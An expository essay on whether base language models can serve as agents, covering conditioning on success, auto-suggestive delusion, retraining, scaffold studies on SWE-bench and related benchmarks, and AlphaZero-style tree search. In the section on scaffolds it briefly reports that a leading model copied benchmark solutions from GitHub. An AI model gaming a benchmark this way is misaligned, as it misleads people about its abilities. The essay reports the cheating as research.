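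Conditioning also has trouble combining the good parts of different attempts. Suppose one traveller took an express train to a junction and then a slow bus to the coast, while another took a slow bus to the junction and then an express to the coast. A planner with a value function for the junction could join the two express journeys. A predictor asked for a fast trip from the first traveller's home has no record of such a trip to continue. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that conditioning can't join attempts this way in general, even with infinite data, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this inability "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers.

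### Mistaking a guess for evidence

Other failures arise because the records leave out something that the people in them knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses one such failure, auto-suggestive delusion, and *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a stock trader. The trader can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, and always makes a profit by buying before a rise and selling before a fall. A model learns from records of the trader's actions and their results, but the records don't include what the trader knew. Half the records read "buy, profit" and half read "sell, profit".

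The model predicts these records as well as anything could. It gives buying and selling a 50% probability each, and after either one it predicts a profit with certainty. If the model does the trading, it buys or sells at random and so makes a profit only half the time, but it still predicts a profit with certainty. A purchase by the trader is evidence that the share will rise. The model's own purchase is random and gives no such evidence, but it looks the same in the model's input.

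Ortega and colleagues describe this as the difference between observing an action and intervening to set it. In the trader's records, p(rise | buy) is 1, and that is the probability a predictor learns. But an agent that buys without knowing the share's prospects needs p(rise | do(buy)), which is ½. Conditioning on profit doesn't help, because every record already ends in profit.

The mistake can compound when an agent acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulated a player facing five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The predictor had a perfect model of a fairly good expert, who knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the predictor plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But the predictor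 also treats its own choice as the expert's, and the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one. Together, the two factors double the odds, so the predictor becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. In one run it played the same bad machine 19 times out of 20 and won five times. When the researchers made it treat only the payouts as evidence, and not its own choices, it settled mostly on the best machine in all three runs they show.

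Ortega and colleagues also point out that asking for success can mislead the model in this way. A transcript that begins "ticket bought" probably comes from a day when seats were available. A model continuing it will tend to act as if seats are available today, even though putting those words at the top doesn't affect whether they are.

This error does less harm the more the agent can see. If the web page shows the number of free seats, the model doesn't have to infer it from the heading or from its own clicks, and the error becomes negligible. The error is worst where people act on things they never write down. For example, a technician might write "restart the database" in a log because of a phone call they didn't record, and a model that writes the same line may continue as if somebody had called.

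### The three-card game

Douglas and colleagues found a related fault that occurs even when the model can see everything. They call it predictor-policy incoherence, and explain it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. A sequence that starts with a diamond but contains a heart always loses.

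Suppose a model learns from players who choose every card at random. Half of them open with a heart, and half of those win, which makes 1/4 of all games. The other half open with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to play two more, which makes 1/8 of all games. Random players therefore win 3/8 of the time, and only a third of the winners opened with a diamond:

p(diamond | success) = (1/8) / (3/8) = 1/3

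A predictor conditioned on success therefore opens with a diamond a third of the time. It wins all of these games, because everyone who opened with a diamond and won played two more diamonds. It wins half of the rest, so its overall success rate is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

Conditioning nearly doubled the success rate, but it made the opening worse. The conditioned model opens with a diamond less often than random players, who do so half the time. Its probabilities for the first card reflect how well each opening works for players who choose the other two cards at random. A diamond is a bad opening for them, but it is the better one for the model, because the model will play the next two cards perfectly. Similarly, a chess model trained mostly on amateur games and conditioned on winning would too rarely choose an opening that wins with exact play but usually goes wrong for amateurs.

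There are two remedies. One is to let the conditioned predictor play many games, keep the ones it wins, train it on those, and repeat. After a diamond it now wins every time and after a heart half the time, so the odds of diamond to heart are twice as high among its wins as among all its games. Each round of retraining therefore doubles the odds of opening with a diamond:

| Player | Odds of diamond to heart | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
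|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Predictor conditioned on success | 1:2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1:1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2:1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4:1 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

It takes one round just to get back to the random players' opening.

The other remedy is tree search, which needs no retraining and works backwards from the end of the game. After two diamonds, a third wins for certain and a heart loses, so the position is worth 1 to a player who takes the better option. After one diamond, another diamond leads to that position and a heart loses, so this position is also worth 1. A heart opening is worth only ½, so the search opens with a diamond the first time it plays. It succeeds because it takes the best value at each branch, whereas the predictor averaged over what players had done.

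This depends on the search reaching the end of the game. A search that looks one card ahead and rates each position by how often random players win from there gives a diamond ¼ and a heart ½. It therefore always opens with a heart and wins half its games, fewer than the conditioned predictor wins without search. Search also doesn't help the model that imitates the stock trader, because that model predicts a profit on both branches.

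### How far retraining can go

Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining on successes works well beyond card games. Their theorem covers any task with a finite number of situations and actions, a fixed number of steps, and a success or failure at the end. If the task has just one step, each round multiplies the odds between two actions by the ratio of their success rates:

odds after *k* rounds = starting odds × [ p(success | a₁) / p(success | a₂) ]ᵏ

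The probability of every action worse than the best one therefore eventually falls toward zero. In longer tasks, the last step improves first. The success rates at the step before it then reflect good play at the last step, so the same argument applies there, and so on back to the start.

An earlier proof in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) supports this. It covers a method that trains a policy on its own actions, weighted by the rewards that followed. When the only rewards are success and failure, this is the same update. The proof shows that no round makes the policy worse and that the policy approaches the best possible one. The usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning has a similar form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that its target is the original model's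 probabilities multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward.

Both proofs assume that the policy can represent any rule exactly and learns from unlimited attempts. Douglas and colleagues also assume that the first policy gives every action some probability, since multiplying zero by any ratio leaves zero. A small starting probability can also be a serious obstacle. If one action succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better one by 1.2. A better action that people take a million times less often than the other would need 76 rounds to become equally likely. With a realistic number of attempts, it might never occur.

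The definition of success also has to stay the same from round to round. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) analyses methods that retrain a policy in rounds to pursue many goals or total rewards at once, and treats the Decision Transformer as roughly one such round. When an attempt at one goal happens to end at another, these methods use it as an example of how to reach the second, which again lets the policy learn from luck. The paper's guarantee of near-optimal behaviour covers only environments that are close to deterministic.

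One round of retraining is enough, in principle, to fix auto-suggestive delusion. When the model trades at random, half of its trades lose money, so training on records of those trades teaches it to predict a profit with 50% probability. It still lacks the trader's information, so it makes no more money than before.

### Experiments with small models

Douglas and colleagues tested both faults. Their first experiment used a padlock with 15 switches, which a player could flip one at a time. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five were random. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code and never needed a second try. It learned the ten fixed settings, but once it had flipped some of the other switches, it predicted that the lock would open, as it always had for the experts. An agent that doesn't know the code should expect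 to try many combinations.

Retraining the model on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, cut the gap between its predictions and the true chance of opening the lock from 1.39 to 0.18 on the researchers' measure. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. As with the trader, retraining corrected the model's predictions without giving it the missing information. The experts' records still helped, because a model trained on random play alone opened the lock in only 0.05% of games.

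The second experiment used tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. A network with 2.68 million parameters learned from all 255,168 possible games. When it moved first, it averaged 0.57 points without conditioning and 0.71 when conditioned on winning. Retraining it twice on games that the conditioned model had played raised the conditioned score to 0.83. Its score when moving second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had moved first in all the games used for retraining.

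The scores fit the theory, but the evidence for the mechanism is weaker. If the model is becoming less incoherent, the difference between its ordinary moves and its moves when conditioned on winning should shrink. It was 4.48 at first, 4.05 after one round and 4.63 after two. Douglas and colleagues point out that the theory predicts a decline only in the long run, so two rounds are too few to test it. The model also still played far from perfectly, since a perfect player who moves first beats a random opponent nearly every time.

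### Why more text does not help

Both faults occur even when the predictions are accurate. Exactly a third of the random players who won the card game opened with a diamond, and the stock trader always profited. A larger model trained on more such records would get closer to these numbers, which cause the faults. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem remains even if the data contain every possible sequence of actions and results, because the hidden information still influenced which actions people took.

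Data that identify skilled people can help. Suppose a tenth of the card players are experts who always play three diamonds. The share of winners who opened with a diamond rises from 33% to 49%, so copying winners is still a poor way to choose an opening. But if the records identify the experts, asking for an expert's game gives a diamond every time. Andreas found that a base model can often recognise what sort of person wrote a text, so a prompt that describes a skilled author may do more good than one that describes only a good result. This works only for skills that some identifiable group of authors already has, and it can't supply the stock trader's private knowledge either.

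### Do language models have these faults?

Language models show what looks like auto-suggestive delusion when they defend claims they have made up. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model's next prediction is based on text that names Maxwell as the author, and people who write such sentences usually know who the author is, so the model may add further details about Maxwell's paper. Douglas and colleagues didn't test language models at this scale and left that to later work.

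The closest evidence comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Very large models were almost always right when all the earlier answers were right, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose. Neither making the models larger nor asking them to write out their working fixed this.

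A predictor should behave this way, because someone who has made many mistakes in addition will probably make more. The model treats the past answers as evidence of their author's competence, much as a model of the card game treats an opening diamond as the first move of a random player. The experiment isn't a clean test of either theory, though, because the researchers supplied the wrong totals, the task offers no choice of strategy, and the models were chat models that had already had some retraining.

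Qwen3 models that reinforcement learning had trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This would make sense if training on results teaches a model to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. But Sinha and colleagues note that the reasoning models also worked out each answer from scratch, without referring to earlier ones, which could explain the result too. When the researchers deleted the earlier turns from ordinary models' input, the effect weakened in those models as well. A scaffold that controls what the model reads may therefore remove part of the problem without retraining.

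## How far does an untouched predictor get in an action loop?

The simplest scaffold passes text back and forth between a model and a computer. Nearly all of today's language-model agents use some version of this loop. Since 2022, researchers have also run base models in it to see how much the models can do without retraining.

### The loop

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program. The scaffold starts a text with the bug report and an explanation of how to write commands. The model continues the text with a thought, such as a guess that the bug is in the code that reads dates, and then a command, such as one that displays that code. The scaffold stops the model as soon as the command is complete, because a base model would otherwise go on to predict the command's output. The scaffold runs the command, adds the real output to the text and has the model continue from there. The loop ends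 when the model writes a marker that means it has finished, or when it reaches the step limit.

The growing text is the agent's memory, and the thoughts let it work things out in writing before it acts. The real outputs also correct some of its mistakes. For example, opening a file can correct a wrong guess about its contents. The loop involves no search, because the model writes one action and the scaffold carries it out.

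*ReAct* (2022) introduced this alternation of thoughts and actions, prompting the model with a few worked examples. One test was ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. In its best trial the model completed 71% of the games, compared with 45% when it wrote actions without thoughts. On a simulated shopping site with over a million products, it succeeded 40% of the time. According to *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024), the model that got 71% was PaLM-540B. This was a Google base model, so an untouched text predictor could already complete simple games in 2022. A post-trained version of GPT-3 did only a little better, at 78%.

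The games may have been easier than they looked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the success to how closely the worked examples resembled the tasks. Trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could make the method perform worse. The models were probably adapting a solution they had just read more than planning a new one.

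In 2023 the open-source program AutoGPT made such loops famous. A user typed in a goal, and GPT-4 chose one step after another to pursue it. But OpenAI had already post-trained that version of GPT-4, so AutoGPT didn't show what a base model could do.

### METR's comparison

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, made the first clean comparison in March 2024 by running GPT-4 as it was before post-training in the same simple scaffold as the versions OpenAI had released. The scaffold had one tool for running shell commands and another for Python code. The 195 tasks included building a small web server, repairing a broken one, making rough numerical estimates and using the web to answer hard questions. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point the agents had stopped improving.

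The base model succeeded at 5% of the tasks. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded at 30%, so post-training added about 25 percentage points. METR's most elaborate agent gained roughly as much from moving up a whole model generation, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

METR then tried to improve the scaffold around the post-trained model. It added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions chose among them. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, which wasn't a statistically significant gain. AutoGPT and a widely used implementation of ReAct did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. The version with eight proposals loosely resembles the tree search that Kokotajlo had in mind in 2020, but it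 rated actions without predicting where they would lead.

The 5% score, from one of the best text predictors of its day, is weaker evidence than it first seems for the "incredibly dumb agentive behaviour" that the sceptic of 2020 expected. METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, which included a short demonstration of an agent at work, and thought better results were likely possible. METR had also chosen some groups of tasks because an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, a later post-trained model, had solved some of the tasks in them, which probably widened the gap.

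The score is too low to reflect only a lack of knowledge. Fifty of the tasks were science questions from a test called GPQA, and they made up 20% of the total score. GPQA questions normally have four possible answers. If METR kept that format, an agent that guessed at random on those questions and failed everything else would also have scored 5%. The base model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and a better prompt might have helped with that.

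### Testing base models on real work

For a while, researchers avoided running base models as agents, even when they wanted to know how good an agent one would make. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *APTBench* that testing base models on real tasks with many steps was "not feasible", because the models struggle with complex instructions. Ordinary exams were a poor substitute. Six base models had nearly the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, yet their post-trained versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software. APTBench therefore turns records of successful attempts into short questions. In one kind, the model sees the first steps of an attempt and chooses which of several plans should come next.

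Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, checked 1,682 of these questions, all about software, and found that 43% did not have exactly one right answer. One question offered the same sentence twice and counted only one copy as correct. Even so, average scores on the software questions ranked ten base models in much the same order as SWE-bench Verified ranked their post-trained versions, with a rank correlation of 0.88. So the questions measure something relevant, but a model that recognises a good next step might still be unable to complete a task.

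A year later, *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified without changing their weights. Eight of the nine people who wrote APTBench, which had called this not feasible, worked on the new paper. In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a bug report and the program's code, and must edit the code to pass a set of tests.

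The researchers adapted two existing scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, in three ways. They formatted the record of each attempt to look like the technical notes and command logs common in pretraining text. They began each attempt with three steps that a post-trained model had taken on the same task, such as looking through the folders, after checking that these steps didn't reveal the solution. They also added two one-time hints, one to edit a file first if the model tried to finish without having edited anything, and one to try something else if it kept repeating a command. The attempt ended if the model made the same mistake again after a hint.

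Each model attempted every task eight times in each scaffold, with at most 30 steps per attempt. The last two columns give the results in OpenHands:

| Base model | Average success, SWE-agent | Average success, OpenHands | Solved at least once in 8 | Solved all 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34% | 39% | 62% | 14% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 38% | 38% | 61% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 33% | 55% | 10% |
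| GLM-4.5 | 16% | 20% | 45% | 2% |
| Gemma4-26B | 7% | 5% | 18% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7% | 4% | 14% | 0% |

The best of these models did far more than the sceptic would have predicted. Repairing an unfamiliar program takes many dependent steps, which the model must choose without a list of legal moves. The best scores on two other benchmarks were lower, at 27% for general command-line work and 29% for research questions that require searching documents.

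The models were also very unreliable. Qwen3.5-35B solved more than four times as many tasks at least once in eight attempts (a measure called pass@8) as it solved in all eight. So on most of the tasks it could solve, success depended on which continuation it happened to sample.

Scores depended heavily on the notation of the record. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% when it wrote its thoughts as ordinary text and put tags around its commands, but 4% when it had to write everything in JSON, a strict format for exchanging data. The same change lowered MiMo-V2.5's score from 42% to 15%. Since a change of notation can remove most of a base model's score, the fact that METR spent only a day or two on the prompt looks like a serious limitation.

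### What changes after post-training

Qin and colleagues compared two of the base models with their post-trained versions:

| Share of attempts on SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Ran tests | 86% | 97% | 77% | 100% |
| Revised the code after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
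| Declared the task finished | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |
| Ended without any change to the code | 23% | 13% | 35% | 2% |

The base models already tested their work in most attempts. Post-training made a much larger difference to what they did after a failed test and to whether they finished. Qwen3.5-35B solved the task in 34% of its attempts but declared that it was finished in only 21%, so in at least 13% it fixed the bug without declaring that it was finished. These attempts still counted as solved because the scaffold graded whatever changes the model had made. This fits a model that predicts what comes next in a log and has no particular tendency to stop once it reaches the goal.

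The two base models failed in different ways. Qwen3.5-35B edited readily, but on the 100-task sample only 44% of its edits that changed anything solved the problem. For MiMo-V2.5 the figure was 63%, but that model more often explored until the attempt ended without trying a repair.

These differences don't isolate the effect of post-training, because Qin and colleagues ran the post-trained models in the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold, without the opening steps and hints that the base models received. The comparison may well understate the gain from post-training, since Yu and colleagues list a score of 69% for the post-trained Qwen3.5-35B, 20 points higher than its score here.

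### What the base models had already read

GPT-4's base model was trained before many records of language-model agents existed. Developers now deliberately add such records in a late stage of pretraining, often called mid-training. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes adding "large-scale synthetic agent trajectories", which are records of attempts generated for training. The base version of GLM-4.5 is one of the six models in the table above. *GLM-5* (2026), which covers the successor model, describes increasing the share of these trajectories in the later stages.

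This blurs the line between a base model and a retrained one. Training on selected records of agents at work is effectively fine-tuning, even if it happens before the developer calls the model finished. It may not involve predicting the whole text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that training a model to predict command outputs as well as the agent's own words lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified by about 10 points, so the recipe trains only on the agent's words. The drop is a little surprising, because learning to predict the environment would improve a model's world model. The suggested explanation is that the outputs are long and noisy, and predicting them takes capacity away from learning the actions.

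Qin and colleagues could estimate how much records of agents matter because they had saved their own model at several points in training. The first stage used general text. The second used higher-quality text, including questions with answers and examples of following instructions, but no records of agents. After this stage the model solved 10% of SWE-bench Verified. The third stage added agent records, and after it the model solved 27%. Two further stages brought it to 31%.

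The second-stage model could already use the scaffold, since 97% of its commands were valid, but only 36% of its attempts produced a change that could be applied to the code. After the third stage, 64% did, and the model also edited and tested much more often. It apparently learned from the records how an agent goes about a task.

But the third stage also quadrupled the length of text that the model trained on, from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000. The record of a repair can easily exceed 8,000 tokens, and the researchers could test the earlier model only by stretching it beyond its trained length. A model that loses track of a long record would also edit and test less. The experiment can't separate the two causes, so the agent records contributed at most the 17-point rise between those two checkpoints, unless the longer texts hurt performance.

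The best estimate for a predictor that wasn't trained on agent data is therefore nearer to 10% than to 39%. That estimate comes from one fairly small model, which had help from the three opening steps. On the 100-task sample, adding those steps raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 24% to 33% and MiMo-V2.5's from 28% to 42%. The steps show the model how to write a command, and they may also point it towards the right files or act like a prompt that describes a skilled author. Using steps from a different post-trained model changed the scores by at most three points.

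Yu and colleagues, who work mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, tested six base models without such help, giving them only the task description. Five solved nothing on SWE-bench Verified, including the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose post-trained version solves 81%. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 20%. It is the only model that both groups ran this way, and Qin and colleagues found a similar 24% without opening steps. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers. Yu and colleagues think Qwen3.5-35B did better than the others because it was familiar with the format of agent records, not because it was better at programming.

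They also showed that a model that scores zero because it can't run the loop may still be able to write the decisive repair after another agent has done the earlier steps. They took successful attempts by leading post-trained models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer programming tasks, and ran the tests after every change to find the step that solved each task. They then replayed each attempt up to just before that step and let a base model take over. Nemotron-3-Super, which had solved nothing on SWE-bench Verified when it had to start from the beginning, completed 35% of these tasks at least once in 32 tries. The smaller Nemotron-3-Nano completed 13%. Another agent had already explored the code and done the preparatory work, so these figures are little evidence of whether the models could have got that far themselves.

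### How much the scaffold matters after post-training

The sceptic believed that the wrapper was the hard part of building an agent. If so, a better wrapper should make a large difference. Several studies from 2026 tested this with post-trained models, and their results conflict.

In February 2026, METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop. GPT-5 did slightly worse in Codex than in METR's Triframe, where several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage because their makers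 designed them to work with a person who checks in.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. The two stronger models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a scaffold to help. The scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. Nearly all the rest was variation from one run to the next. Scaffolds had a larger effect on token use, and Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

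One of the three scaffolds, mini-swe-agent, is a program of about a hundred lines with a single tool for running commands. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks with it. For programming, at least, the wrapper was almost trivial to build once the model had been post-trained, though the sceptic expected it to be very hard.

Other studies found much larger effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on questions that require browsing, reading files and running code. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in a ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold with separate roles for planning, acting and checking. These figures exclude attempts affected by a software fault. If those attempts are counted as failures, the largest gap between scaffolds for this model was 14 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude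 models, this was true on the easier questions but not on the harder ones.

The ReAct loop in this experiment also had different tools from the other scaffolds, including a web browser instead of a search tool. Opus gained about as much from a simpler scaffold that wrote a plan and then carried it out as it did from the one with three roles, and those two scaffolds had the same tools. So the tools may explain much of the 28 points. Starace also ran the models with their built-in reasoning turned off, which probably made scaffolds that force planning more useful. Structure alone had its clearest effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, which did far worse on the easier questions with the plan-first scaffold than with the other two.

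In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues come closest to contradicting Dan and colleagues. They analysed a public leaderboard covering 18 models and found that, after allowing for price and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. But they mostly compare one general-purpose scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python, with specialised scaffolds built for a particular benchmark. They acknowledge that a weak general-purpose scaffold would make the specialised ones look good. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the tasks.

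The evidence on programming conflicts too. In the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), scores on SWE-bench Verified range from 34% to 54% across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73% to 78% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. This suggests that better models need less help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports evidence against this. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5's scores in Claude Code and in a standard scaffold differed by 9.5 points, while the six leading models were within 4.9 points of one another in the standard scaffold. That is hard to reconcile with METR's result for the same model and product. One possible reason is that the original benchmark allowed cheating. Dan and colleagues report that a leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved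 only 237 of those tasks once they blocked the site. A scaffold that makes it easier to fetch such solutions would raise the score without making the model a better agent.

The small effects mostly come from comparisons where every scaffold gave a capable model a command line that could do almost anything the task required. Larger effects tend to appear when the tools differ or the model is weaker. Scaffolds can also change how a model works without changing how good it is overall. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines agents that try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 looked at images at a rate of 3% in Claude Code and 62% in a scaffold built for the benchmark. Choosing the best scaffold for each task after the fact would have given both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 a perfect score, although some of that gain would come from having several tries.

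## What does tree search need, and can a text predictor supply it?

A model in a simple action loop gets an action's result only after taking the action. Tree search predicts the results of several actions and compares them before the agent acts. Kokotajlo cited AlphaZero as an example of how well this can work, but AlphaZero's search relied on several things that a text predictor doesn't obviously have.

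### What AlphaZero's search uses

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search program that knows the rules of the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that the network takes in a position and returns a prior, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. The rules supply everything else the search needs: a list of legal actions, a world model that gives the exact position after any move, and a test for whether the game is over and who has won.

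In a match of 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network guided the search to the promising ones.

Kokotajlo describes AlphaZero as tree search plus a predictor of who would win, which is roughly right but leaves out the rules of the game and how the predictor learned. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, searching before each move. Training moved the network's priors toward the moves the search had favored, and its values toward the actual results. Its values therefore predict the results of games between players as strong as AlphaZero, whereas a model trained on human games would predict the results of games between humans. The short search in the three-card game went wrong for a similar reason.

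### One simulation

The search builds a tree from the current position, called the root, and normally adds one position in each simulation. The program first *selects* a path by starting at the root and repeatedly taking the action with the highest score (the formula is below) until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. It *expands* the tree by adding that position, and *evaluates* the position by running the network once. If the game is over there, the program uses the real result instead of the network's value. Finally, it *backs up* the value by including it in the average for each action along the path and adding one to that action's visit count. In a two-player game, the value switches sign from one level to the next, since a good position for one player is bad for the other.

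AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move in training. In its matches it played whichever move had the most visits at the end.

Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, a guide to the method behind Leela Chess Zero, gives the score of an action as

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value returned by earlier simulations through the action, and P is the action's prior. N is the number of visits to the position where the program is choosing, *n* is the number of times it has chosen this action there, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours actions that have turned out well, and the second favours actions with a high prior that the search has rarely tried.

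Suppose a program that buys train tickets has two options on a results page. It can click the cheapest train, which has a prior of 0.8 and a value of 0.4, or change the date, which has a prior of 0.2 and a value of 0.7. The values are estimated chances of getting a ticket. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *c* be 1 and let every simulation through an option return that option's value. Evaluating the root counts as a visit, so N is 1 at the first simulation. An untried option has a Q of 0.

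| Simulation | Score, cheapest train | Score, change the date | Option tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Cheapest train |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.28 | Cheapest train |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.63 | Cheapest train |
| 11 | 0.64 | 0.66 | Change the date |
| 12 | 0.65 | 1.05 | Change the date |
| 26 | 0.77 | 0.76 | Cheapest train |

The search does not try changing the date, the better option, in its first ten simulations, because that option's score grows only with the square root of N. On the eleventh it tries that option, gets a value of 0.7, and stays with it until the twenty-fifth. After 100 simulations, changing the date has 76 visits and the cheapest train has 24. A program that sampled from the prior would click the cheapest train 80% of the time.

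How soon the search finds a good action depends heavily on the prior. If changing the date had a prior of 0.01 and the cheapest train 0.99, the search would first try changing the date on simulation 1,793, far beyond AlphaZero's 800. In training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root so that the search sometimes tries unlikely moves. The starting value of untried actions also matters. According to Lc0, Leela Chess Zero gives an untried move a starting value somewhat below the current position's average, instead of 0. With a starting value of 0.4 and the original priors, the search would try changing the date on the fifth simulation.

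### When the value is wrong

Suppose the 0.7 is wrong. The traveller has to arrive on Tuesday, but the value function doesn't account for this, and changing the date has only a 10% chance of producing a useful ticket. The search allocates its visits exactly as before, so the program changes the date and succeeds 10% of the time. Sampling from the prior would have succeeded 34% of the time. More simulations concentrate the search further on the wrong action, and after 800, about nine tenths of the visits go to changing the date.

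Search can correct the error if the values of later positions are more accurate. Suppose the first visit to the new option returns 0.7, but every later visit reaches a page of trains on the wrong day and returns 0.1. The second visit lowers the average to 0.4, and on the thirteenth simulation the search goes back to the cheapest train.

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search works well with a neural network partly because it averages the network's evaluations. The network's errors tend to cancel out over a large part of the tree, whereas traditional chess search takes the best value at each branch and so passes the largest errors up to the root. But averaging only cancels errors that differ from one position to another. If the value function never takes Tuesday into account, it overrates all the positions after a date change.

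### Asking the model for the parts

Leo Gao's *Building AGI Using Language Models*, the proposal to ask a language model for each part of the search, dates from August 2020, a few months before the LessWrong exchange. Its parts correspond to AlphaZero's as follows:

| Part of the search | AlphaZero | Gao's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | The rules list them | The model lists things one could do |
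| World model | The rules give the next position | The model says what would happen next |
| Prior | The network gives move probabilities | The model's probability for each suggestion could serve |
| Value function | The network, trained on its own games | The model says how much reward the actions would bring |
| Test for the end | The rules | Not specified |

The actions in Gao's tree search are large, such as "figure out the cheapest way to buy paperclips". Once the search has chosen one, the model breaks it into smaller goals, and eventually into commands or key presses. Using large actions fairly directly addresses the 2020 sceptic's worry about millions of small steps, since a single branch of the tree can represent an afternoon's work. The agent's memory is a summary that the model writes and occasionally prunes.

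Gao called the proposal a thought experiment and considered GPT-3 too poor at modelling the world to make it work. It depended on larger models being much better at this. Gao also writes that the model's answers would approximate what an average human thinks would happen next. That may be good enough for everyday events, but a human's guess about the price of paperclips on eBay can be wrong. Because the search has no access to the real listing, it would favour the plans with the best predicted results, even when those predictions are too optimistic.

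### How large is the tree?

A chess player has about 35 legal moves on a typical turn, whereas a language model chooses among some 50,000 tokens at each step. This means there are about 1,200 possible sequences of two chess moves, compared with 2.5 billion possible sequences of two tokens. There are roughly as many possible sequences of 26 tokens, about one sentence, as there are possible chess games with 80 turns.

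These numbers exaggerate the problem, because nearly all sequences of tokens are gibberish and the model gives them almost no probability. At a perplexity of 5, a 20-token sentence has about 10¹⁴ plausible versions instead of 10⁹⁴. A forum post titled *Proposal* suggests searching over compressed text. A compression program can use the model's probabilities to encode likely text in few symbols and unlikely text in many, so a search that chooses these symbols instead of tokens finds sensible messages near the root. With binary symbols, the 20-token sentence takes about 46 choices.

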